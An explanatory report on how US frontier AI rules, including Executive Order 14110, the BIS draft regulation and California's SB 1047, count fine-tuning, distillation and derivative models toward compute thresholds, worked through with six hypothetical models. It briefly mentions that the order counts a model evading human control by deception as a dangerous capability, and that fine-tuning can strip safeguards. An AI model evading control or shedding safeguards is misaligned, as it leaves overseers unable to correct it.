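# How United States frontier AI rules count fine-tuning and derivative models toward compute thresholds

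## Training compute, later training and six test models

A compute threshold is a legal dividing line based on how much arithmetic went into training an AI model. Lawmakers in the United States have mostly set it at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and companies whose models pass it take on duties such as reporting or safety testing. Three measures have shaped the subject. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. A narrower California law, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026. All three use the same number, but they differ in what they count toward it. The difference matters because companies usually keep training a model after the first round, and where they release the weights, other companies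 can train it further too.

### Operations and how to estimate them

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most operations in AI training involve floating-point numbers, so the usual abbreviation is FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations over the whole of training. This total is easy to confuse with chip speed, which chip makers advertise in FLOP per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend much of their time in training waiting for data.

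For language models there is a short formula. A model consists of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. The result is six operations per parameter per token, the figure that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out for the transformer, the standard design for language models. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token:

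training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 operations. That matches Meta's own total and is a little over a third of 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared this estimate with a more detailed calculation that includes the extra work of relating tokens to one another in long texts. The detailed figure was 4.06×10^25, about 6 percent higher, a difference that matters only if a model is very close to the threshold.

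Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the training compute of Trinity Large at 1.3×10^24 operations on this basis. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and it was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion would make the result about thirty times too high.

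A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Meta trained its 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak near 10^15 operations per second. If they ran at 40 percent of peak (an assumption within the usual range of 20 to 60 percent), 3.8×10^25 operations would take about 67 days. Erben and colleagues found that the two kinds of estimate differ by a factor of 1.4 on average for models that have both. Two careful estimates of the same model could therefore be 8×10^25 and 1.1×10^26.

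### How developers make and improve a model

Pretraining comes first and has usually taken most of the compute. The model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict the next token, with its weights changing slightly after each batch. The resulting base model has learned a lot from the text but does not yet follow instructions well. Pretraining can also have more than one stage. Meta, for example, followed its main run with continued pretraining on longer texts.

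All training after pretraining is called post-training. In fine-tuning, a developer keeps adjusting the weights using the same arithmetic as in pretraining, but with a smaller, more selective dataset, such as mathematics or example answers to questions. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that fine-tuning differs from pretraining only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. This makes drafting a law awkward, because nothing in the computation itself marks where pretraining ends and fine-tuning begins.

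Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. The model produces attempts at a task, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers combine reinforcement learning with fine-tuning to train models that reason through hard problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, describes these combinations as multi-stage pipelines. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts rather than updating the weights.

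In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. This changes the student's weights but not the teacher's. One example in Pistillo and Villalobos is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. In merging, a developer combines the weights of several trained models into one set, for instance by averaging them. This produces new weights with almost no additional computation.

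Other improvements leave the weights alone. A developer can connect a model to a browser, a code editor or other software through a program that Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls a "harness"; Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A developer can also let the model write out thousands of tokens of working before it answers. That takes inference compute, at about two operations per parameter per token, since there is no backward pass. If a 405-billion-parameter model wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost would be roughly 8×10^16 operations, which is nothing beside its training. A billion such answers would cost about twice its pretraining, and its weights would still be exactly what they were. (Training a model to reason at length is a different matter. That is reinforcement learning, and it does change the weights.)

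Estimates of how much compute later training uses, compared with pretraining, have changed over time. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 percent of pretraining compute in the usual case and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Erben and colleagues make an educated guess of 1 percent for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, but report that about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, went to post-training. Most developers publish no breakdown. Later training can also add capability far out of proportion to the operations it uses.

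### Why legislators chose compute

The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before releasing a model, and can estimate it before training starts from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Capability tests require a trained model. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental prices, and that a 10^25 run costs a tenth as much. A cloud provider could also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

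Scaling laws link training compute to capability. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly as compute grows. By their fitted curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Lower loss has tended to come with better performance on practical tasks. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, and warns that better training methods will let developers build highly capable models below any fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler largely accept this and would use a threshold only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

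These scaling laws describe pretraining, so they give little guidance on how to count later training. Heim and Koessler concluded in 2024 that regulators should count only pretraining, because later training had no comparable scaling law, it was small, and measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden. A year later, Heim co-authored the Joint Research Centre study, which recommends the opposite default of counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights. The settings differ, since that study was advice on the European Union's AI Act, which refers to "cumulative" computation. But Heim and his co-authors also acknowledge that they would probably not have foreseen DeepSeek's heavy post-training a year earlier. Of the three arguments for ignoring later training, the claim that it is small has weakened the most, while measuring every version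 remains as burdensome as before.

### Four questions for a counting rule

Anyone writing a compute threshold into law must decide which operations to count, from which training runs and by which company, and how high to set the threshold.

Deciding which operations to count is technically the hardest part. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, the search that produced each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11, so the total changes more than five hundredfold depending on whether the search counts as training. They would count the search because its moves were useful mainly to the model learning from them. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, as well as the compute used for a teacher model's original training.

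The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, which is industry guidance, counts every operation equally whatever its numerical precision. It excludes versions of a model that the developer abandoned and calculations repeated only to save memory. Excluding abandoned versions matters because most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

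Combined models are even harder to count. If a developer assembles ten models of 10^25 operations each into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the largest part, 10^25, rather than the sum, 10^26. For merged models with different training data, however, they recommend adding up the separate training compute, and it is difficult to see what principle separates the two cases.

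Training compute can be counted cumulatively, by adding the operations of every training stage behind a model, or per run, by comparing each run with the threshold separately. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a developer whose existing model is below the threshold and who wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would exceed the threshold. Training the existing model further, using an amount of compute that is itself below the threshold, might produce a comparable model, but only cumulative counting would put that model over the threshold.

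Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough chips can continue its training, which raises the question of which company the compute should count toward. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, and Pistillo and Villalobos report that over 80,000 of them were modified versions of Llama. Legislators could count the base model's entire training compute toward the company that modifies it, count only the operations that company added, or leave responsibility with the original developer. Under the first option, the modifying company would need to know the base model's total, which the original developer may never have published.

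The European threshold is 10^25, a tenth of the American one, so it covers far more models. Sexton, citing Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models were above 10^25 by June 2025 and that only a handful were thought to be above 10^26. A law can also set a second, lower threshold for modifications of a model that has already crossed the main one.

### The six test models

This report compares the rules by applying them to the same six hypothetical models. For simplicity, every operation that the table lists for training counts as training, including those used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the weights.

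| Model | Starting point | What happens next | Training operations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Company 1 pretrains with 7×10^25 | Company 1 adds 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.1×10^26 |
| B | Company 1 pretrains with 7×10^25 and openly releases the weights | Company 2 adds 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.1×10^26 |
| C | Company 1 releases an open-weight base of 2×10^26 | Company 2 fine-tunes it with 10^24 | 2.01×10^26 |
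| D | The same base as C | Company 2 adds 4×10^25 of training | 2.4×10^26 |
| E | A developer trains a student with 5×10^24 on the outputs of a 2×10^26 teacher | Nothing further | 5×10^24, or 2.05×10^26 with the teacher's training |
| F | A developer trains a model with 5×10^25 | The developer adds long reasoning and tools, but no training | 5×10^25 |

In models A and B, neither training stage exceeds 10^26 operations, but their sum does. The two models differ only in who carries out the later stage. That stage uses 4×10^25 operations, slightly more than Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. This is 57 percent of the pretraining compute in the example, well above the shares that Heim and Koessler or Erben and colleagues report. A smaller later stage would also bring the total above 10^26 if pretraining were closer to that threshold.

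Models C and D both start from a base already far above 10^26. The second company adds 0.5% of the base's compute in C and 20% in D. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the added compute would cost roughly $700,000 for C and $28 million for D, so a small firm could plausibly build C but probably not D.

E's own training used 2.5 percent as much compute as its teacher's. The definition does not specify whether one company owns both models. F's weights have not changed since its training ended, and any improvement comes from the software around it and the inference compute that its developer or users are willing to pay for.

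## Executive Order 14110: total compute in the order, single runs in the draft regulation

Executive Order 14110 is the earliest of the three measures and the only federal one. It applies its 10^26 threshold to the compute with which a model "was trained". Ten months later, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to implement the order, but applied the same threshold to a "training run". This difference can determine whether anyone has to report models A and B.

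### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they secured the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, issued guidance on these tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on certain subjects, such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

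The order did not require companies to run tests or hold back any model. Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would push companies to test anyway, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

President Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President prepare American industry to supply the national defence. One provision allows the government to demand information and records from companies, including for studies of what the industrial base can do. In its draft regulation, published in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would come to depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know who was developing those models and how reliable they were. The power to collect information suits a reporting duty well, but it would have been a much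 weaker basis for deciding when a company could release a model.

Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary to define the "technical conditions" that determined which models had to be reported, and to update them regularly. Until those were defined, the duty applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Computing clusters had to be reported separately if they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

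### A definition based on capability

Section 3(k) of the order defined a dual-use foundation model without a compute threshold. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (without human labels), and works across a wide range of contexts. It also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards that make it refuse such tasks.

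The words "easily modified" meant that a developer could not escape the definition by releasing a base model without a dangerous skill if someone else could easily add that skill. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, observed that customising released weights typically takes much less knowledge and computing power than training a new model, and that people can use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. But the clause applied to the base model, and so to the company that built it. The order created no category for the modified copy and did not quantify "easily" in operations or in dollars.

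How this definition relates to the compute threshold is less clear. Developers may have had to report only models that met both tests. Commerce seems to have read the order that way, since its notice describes the reporting duty as applying to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions. Alternatively, meeting the compute threshold may have been enough until the Secretary replaced it, as the interim wording, "any model", suggests.

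On either reading, developers did not have to report a model below the threshold, however dangerous it was or could easily become. Model F, at 5×10^25 operations, would be exempt even if its tools and long reasoning made it excellent at hacking. The Secretary could have changed this, because the order did not require the technical conditions to be about compute. When Commerce asked for comments in 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued for thresholds based on performance in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, recommended in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* that Commerce regularly update the compute thresholds, partly because of fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining.

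### The lower threshold for biological data

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations is a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler use, a run of that size costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. They report that by July 2024 one biological model had an estimated total above 10^23, and no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

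Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold for biology makes sense. Specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structures, lack established scaling laws comparable to those for language models, and data quality matters much more for them. They also need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers.

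The biological condition is a good reason to think that a model only had to meet the interim numbers, and not section 3(k) as well. A model trained on protein sequences hardly learns from "broad data" or works across a wide range of contexts, as section 3(k) requires. If both tests had applied, the 10^23 threshold would have covered almost nothing.

Cumulative counting can also be the more lenient method. Suppose a developer takes a general language model trained with 5×10^25 operations and trains it further on DNA sequences with 2×10^23. If the runs are counted together, the model meets neither of the order's conditions, because its training data are mainly text and its total is below 10^26. If the second run is counted alone, its data are entirely biological and its compute is twice the 10^23 threshold for biological models. The draft regulation would not have resolved this, because Commerce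 included only the 10^26 threshold in it and left biological models to a separate survey.

### The draft regulation of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency for export controls and surveys of defence-related industry, published the draft regulation on 11 September 2024. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone located in the country. They would have had to notify BIS each quarter of "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations" that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions on the subjects listed in the order, which they would have had 30 days to answer. Failure to comply could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer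 Brown (2024).

The draft defined "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It listed pretraining techniques alongside fine-tuning techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide the training. Fine-tuning therefore clearly counted as training under the draft. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order itself contains nothing on how to treat fine-tuning, so a company could have argued that "trained" in the order meant pretrained.

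BIS also specified that a multiply-accumulate, the step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, counts as two operations. This matches the usual formula for training compute. A company that counted each such step as one operation would roughly halve its total. Model D's total would fall from 2.4×10^26 to about 1.2×10^26, and model A's from 1.1×10^26 to about 5.5×10^25. The order's own definition didn't settle how to count the step. It covered any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving the relevant numbers, so on a literal reading even storing a value would count.

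BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. That range covers clusters as well as models, so it doesn't show how many companies had trained a model above 10^26. Probably almost none had, because BIS also wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

### Models A and B under the two texts

If the order's threshold applies to all the compute used to train model A, the 7×10^25 operations of pretraining and 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning add up to 1.1×10^26, and Company 1 has to report. The total would pass the threshold three quarters of the way through the reinforcement learning, but Company 1 would have to report earlier because the order also covered planned training. If the draft's threshold applies to each run separately, the larger run is 7×10^25 operations and no report is due. The sums are the same for model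 B, although they involve two companies.

One argument for adding the training stages together under the order comes from its wording. In section 4.2(b), the quantity of computing power describes a model, and a finished model is the product of all its training. The White House used the term "training run" in section 4.2(c), on foreign customers who train large models with American cloud providers, but not in section 4.2(b). A practical argument is that two models with the same capabilities pose the same risks, whether they were trained in one run or two.

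The main weakness of this reading is that the order omits the word "cumulative", which European legislators included in their threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore consider the order unclear and suggest adding the word as one possible fix. California's SB 53 has since avoided the problem by expressly counting later training. Still, "trained using" more naturally refers to all of the training than to part of it, so total compute seems to me the better reading.

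The draft regulation instead applies its threshold to a training run, and the word "any" suggests that each run is assessed separately. The definition includes fine-tuning but does not add runs together. A single fine-tuning run above the threshold would therefore trigger a report, while two smaller stages would not, even if their total exceeded it. This makes reporting easier, because a company knows how much compute its next run will use and can report it six months ahead without investigating the history of weights it downloaded. It also avoids adding up operations that may not be comparable, since Epoch AI points out that different training techniques convert compute into capability at different rates.

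Model A's pretraining and reinforcement learning could still arguably count as one run, because the draft gave "training" and "training run" the same definition, and "any process" by which a model learns could cover both stages. Otherwise a developer planning 1.2×10^26 operations could stay under the threshold by stopping at 9×10^25, saving the weights and starting a "new" run the next morning. BIS included no rule about pauses or changes of data to show where one run ends, but it could reasonably have treated this interrupted training as a single process. That reading is harder to apply to model A, because its training method changes between stages, and harder still to apply to model B, because two unconnected companies would have to be conducting one run.

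It is doubtful that BIS meant to change the method of counting. Its notice describes the draft as including the order's technical conditions, but also lists the "training run" wording among "proposed updated" parameters. Mayer Brown noticed that BIS had raised the networking speed in the cluster condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, yet described the model threshold as the same as the order's. BIS also cited Epoch AI's tracking of large models for its claim about models in use. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, describes training compute as "pretrain + finetune", a total. The choice had little practical effect in 2024, because if no model's total exceeded 10^26, no single run did either.

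The table applies both texts to all six models, on the assumptions that the companies are American, the models satisfy any capability test, and a teacher model's training compute does not count toward its student model.

| Model | Order, adding all training behind the model | Draft regulation, taking each run separately |
|---|---|---|
| A | Company 1 reports 1.1×10^26 | No report; the largest run is 7×10^25 |
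| B | Company 2 reports 1.1×10^26 | No report; the largest run is 7×10^25 |
| C | Company 1 reports the base, and Company 2 reports 2.01×10^26 | Company 1 reports the base |
| D | Company 1 reports the base, and Company 2 reports 2.4×10^26 | Company 1 reports the base |
| E | No report for the student | No report for the student |
| F | No report | No report |

### Who would have reported B and C

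Under the order, Company 2 would have to report model B, because Company 1's base is below the threshold and Company 1 is not developing the later model. The "easily modified" clause does not change this, since it adds nothing to the base's compute, and training that costs some $28 million is not an easy modification anyway. But Company 2 may not know that it has to report. It added 4×10^25 operations, so the total passes 10^26 only if the base used more than 6×10^25. Company 2 can easily estimate the base's compute if Company 1 has published the parameter count and number of training tokens, but otherwise it has to guess.

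Under the draft, nobody would have to report B. *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the duty as applying to the covered person that conducts a run above 10^26, and neither company has conducted one.

Model C shows the opposite problem. Company 1 must report its 2×10^26 base under both the order and the draft regulation. Company 2 then adds 10^24 operations. On the cumulative reading of the order, its model was trained with 2.01×10^26 operations, so it must report too. So would a startup that spent $70 on 10^20 operations of fine-tuning. With a popular open-weight base, the government could receive thousands of reports about nearly identical models. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining because of this burden, and it is the best argument for the draft's approach. From Company 1's report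 alone, the government would learn that the base exists and how it performed in testing, but not whether Company 2 has, for example, removed its safeguards.

The draft's gap is therefore more serious for B than for C, because in B the government may not learn at all about a model whose total training compute exceeds the threshold. In C, it knows about the base model but not the modification.

BIS had two other ways of learning about such models, though neither was certain to work. Once a company had notified it of one large run, BIS could ask about any dual-use foundation model the company was developing, so a developer with another run above 10^26 might have had to describe model A as well. The cluster condition could also have required a company to report. But a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1, with 16,384 H100 chips, has only about a sixth of the speed in that condition, and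 at 40 percent of peak speed it could still complete model A's pretraining in about four months.

### Comments, the survey and the rescission

Industry groups noticed that the definition was vague, but worried that it covered too much. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) complained of a "lack of clarity" about training and training runs and asked BIS to list activities that companies would not have to report. It also considered the estimate of 5,000 hours of paperwork a year, or about 333 for each of 15 companies, far too low.

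CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) both wanted a consistent way of measuring compute and pointed to the Frontier Model Forum's principles. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommends that BIS mirror them. Those principles fit a cumulative reading better than a per-run one. The Forum refers throughout to a model's total training compute, and where developers combine separately trained models and then train the result together, it counts all the resulting computation. To limit paperwork, it proposes that a developer with several variants of one base above the threshold report only the best of them every six months. That would spare Company 1 from reporting each of its versions, but it doesn't settle what Company 2 should do in model C. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further than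 the Forum, recommending that all the compute a project uses be counted.

BIS never adopted any of these methods in a final reporting rule, but in January 2025 it wrote an explicit fine-tuning limit into a separate export-control rule. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), approved data-centre operators could fine-tune a controlled model using no more than 25 percent of the operations in its original training.

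On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. According to the Federal Register notice, the survey gathered the information section 4.2(a) called for. The draft regulation would have required quarterly reports, though companies that had already answered would have submitted only additions and changes. Because the Defense Production Act protects such answers as confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the companies added together the compute from their training stages.

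President Trump revoked the order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on 20 January 2025, when the reporting regulation was still only a proposal, and notified Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Commerce's power to survey companies came from the Defense Production Act and an earlier delegation, so the revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports but left that power in place. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, instead directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

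## SB 1047: when further training made a new covered model

Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the Commerce Department's draft regulation had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, gained one that summer. Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a large model heavily enough would have become the developer of a new "covered model". It would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Fine-tuning would have had this effect only if the starting model was covered, and the base of models A and B, at 7×10^25 operations, was not.

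### Two routes to coverage

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in late August, defines a covered model in two ways. A model is covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in the executive order, and cost more than $100 million. A model is also covered if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3×10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

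For these tests, the developer calculates cost by multiplying the computing power used by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training or fine-tuning. Owning chips or negotiating a discount therefore doesn't lower the figure, and neither does a fall in prices halfway through. Salaries and data don't count. The developer makes the estimate, which only has to be reasonable. From January 2026 the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer prices.

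The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating both operation counts by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking account of federal thresholds and of how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. If the agency had adopted none, the original counts would have stayed in force. Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million and $10 million floors.

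### From similar performance to a fixed fine-tuning threshold

As introduced, the bill had no cost tests or fine-tuning threshold, but it covered smaller models that performed like large ones. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and to any model that could reasonably be expected to score similarly on common benchmarks. Another clause added models that fell short on a specific benchmark but had similar general capability. Models E and F could both have been covered if they performed well enough. But a modified copy of another model was a "derivative model" no matter how much fine-tuning it had received, and only an "entirely independently trained" model was exempt from that label.

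The words "in 2024" after the operation count were a drafting mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), notes that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The California Legislature's draft of 8 April removed them and reworded the performance test. A model now qualified if it was trained with enough compute that one could expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because that standard was fixed at 2024 performance, the compute needed to qualify would have fallen as training methods improved. The new wording also tied expected performance to the model's own training compute, so it is a poor fit for model E, which gets much of its ability from its teacher, and for model F, which relies on tools and long reasoning.

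On 5 June, the California Legislature's next major redraft deleted the performance test and added the $100 million training-cost floor. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely, called this "The Big Flip" because it replaced an alternative way for a model to be covered with an extra condition. He thought the change severely weakened the bill and blamed industry lobbying. Wiener defended the changes as focusing the bill on well-resourced developers of the largest models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The floor probably excluded few models at first. In February, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), had already described systems above 10^26 operations as costing over $100 million to train.

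The June 5 draft also contained the first fine-tuning threshold. A model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. Company 2's later training is 57 percent of the base's compute in model B, but 20 percent in model D. So B would have stopped being a derivative, while D would have remained one despite using more than twice as much compute in total. Losing derivative status would not by itself have made B a covered model, since it would still have needed 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million.

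The percentage threshold lasted about two weeks. On 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed replacing it with a fixed 3×10^25 operations and treating any covered model fine-tuned with that much compute as a new covered model. The committee approved the bill the same day by 8 votes to 0, and the amended text followed two days later, according to the bill history on FastDemocracy. A fixed number is easier to apply because the fine-tuning company no longer has to know how much compute went into the base. The June 5 draft had required developers to give others enough information to work this out. A fixed number also becomes stricter relative to the base as models grow, since 3×10^25 is 30 percent of a base of 10^26 operations but would be 3 percent of a base of 10^27. It is 15 percent of D's base, and the change made D a new covered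 model instead of a derivative.

The July text had no cost test for fine-tuning. Law-firm summaries of it by Orrick (2024) and in Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024) mention the 3×10^25 threshold without a dollar amount. The $10 million floor came in amendments that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the floor in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as permanent protection for the open-source community and stressed that no agency could change the amount. By 22 August, the California Legislature's text had the same definition of a covered model as the enrolled bill.

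### What the dollar floors meant in practice

Whether the floors mattered depends on the price of computing. Suppose that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and achieves 40 percent of its peak speed, which is about 989 trillion operations per second. In an hour it performs 0.4 × (9.89×10^14) × 3,600 ≈ 1.42×10^18 operations, so:

cost ≈ operations ÷ (1.42×10^18) × price per hour

Training with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The table's last column gives the hourly price per chip at which the cost would equal the floor. Below that price, the training would fail the cost test.

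| Training | Operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Floor | Price at which cost equals floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of the training route | 10^26 | $140 million | $100 million | $1.42 |
| Models A and B, both stages | 1.1×10^26 | $154 million | $100 million | $1.29 |
| Base of models C and D | 2×10^26 | $281 million | $100 million | $0.71 |
| Threshold of the fine-tuning route | 3×10^25 | $42 million | $10 million | $0.47 |
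| Later training of model D | 4×10^25 | $56 million | $10 million | $0.36 |

At $2 an hour, any model that reaches the operation thresholds has already passed the dollar floors, so the operation counts alone decide which models are covered. The gap is especially wide for fine-tuning, where $10 million buys about 7×10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. A company could therefore spend $40 million fine-tuning a covered model without creating a new one.

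If an H100 costs less than about $1.42 an hour, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, and the bill's $100 million floor decides whether a model is covered. At $1 an hour, a model would need more than 1.4×10^26 operations to be covered, and this effective threshold would keep rising as prices fell. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations corresponds to almost exactly $1 an hour. A developer could also reach $70 million at $2 an hour by training with 8-bit numbers, because an H100 processes them twice as fast and the bill counts operations regardless of their precision.

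Cheaper computing would also have meant that fine-tuning created a new covered model in fewer cases, because the base model had to be covered already. A base model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would cost $84 million at $1 an hour, so it would not be covered, and fine-tuning it could not create a new covered model.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, written after the August amendments, Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and presumed that 3×10^25 would cost less than $10 million. On the assumptions above, the first forecast requires the price per operation to fall by 29 percent from its level at $2 an hour, and the second requires it to fall by 76 percent. Lower rents can reduce that price, and so can newer chips, because they perform more operations per hour.

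He concluded that the agency would be able to raise the operation counts but not, in effect, lower them. At $2 an hour, it could still have lowered the training threshold a little, to about 7×10^25 operations, the amount that $100 million buys, but going further would not have covered any more models. This undercuts one of the Assembly committee's reasons for letting the agency update the counts, which was that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing critical harm. Such a model would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour, far below the $100 million floor. The committee recognised that new legislation might be necessary if 10^26 operations became cheap, but covering a dangerous 10^25 model would have required it from the start.

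The committee also worried that the fine-tuning threshold was too high. Leaked figures, which it treated with caution, suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times less data. Yet the original developer would have been responsible for versions fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original training compute, and the committee doubted that anyone could guarantee their safety. It wanted the agency to be able to adjust the threshold as evidence came in. The August floor then prevented the agency from lowering the threshold below about 7×10^24 operations if compute cost $2 an hour, or twice that at $1.

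### When the base is below the threshold

The main gap in the fine-tuning route is that it requires "fine-tuning a covered model", and the base of models A and B isn't one. At $2 an hour, the base would also fall about $2 million short of the cost floor. The route therefore doesn't apply to either model, even though the 4×10^25 operations of later training exceed the fine-tuning threshold in both cases.

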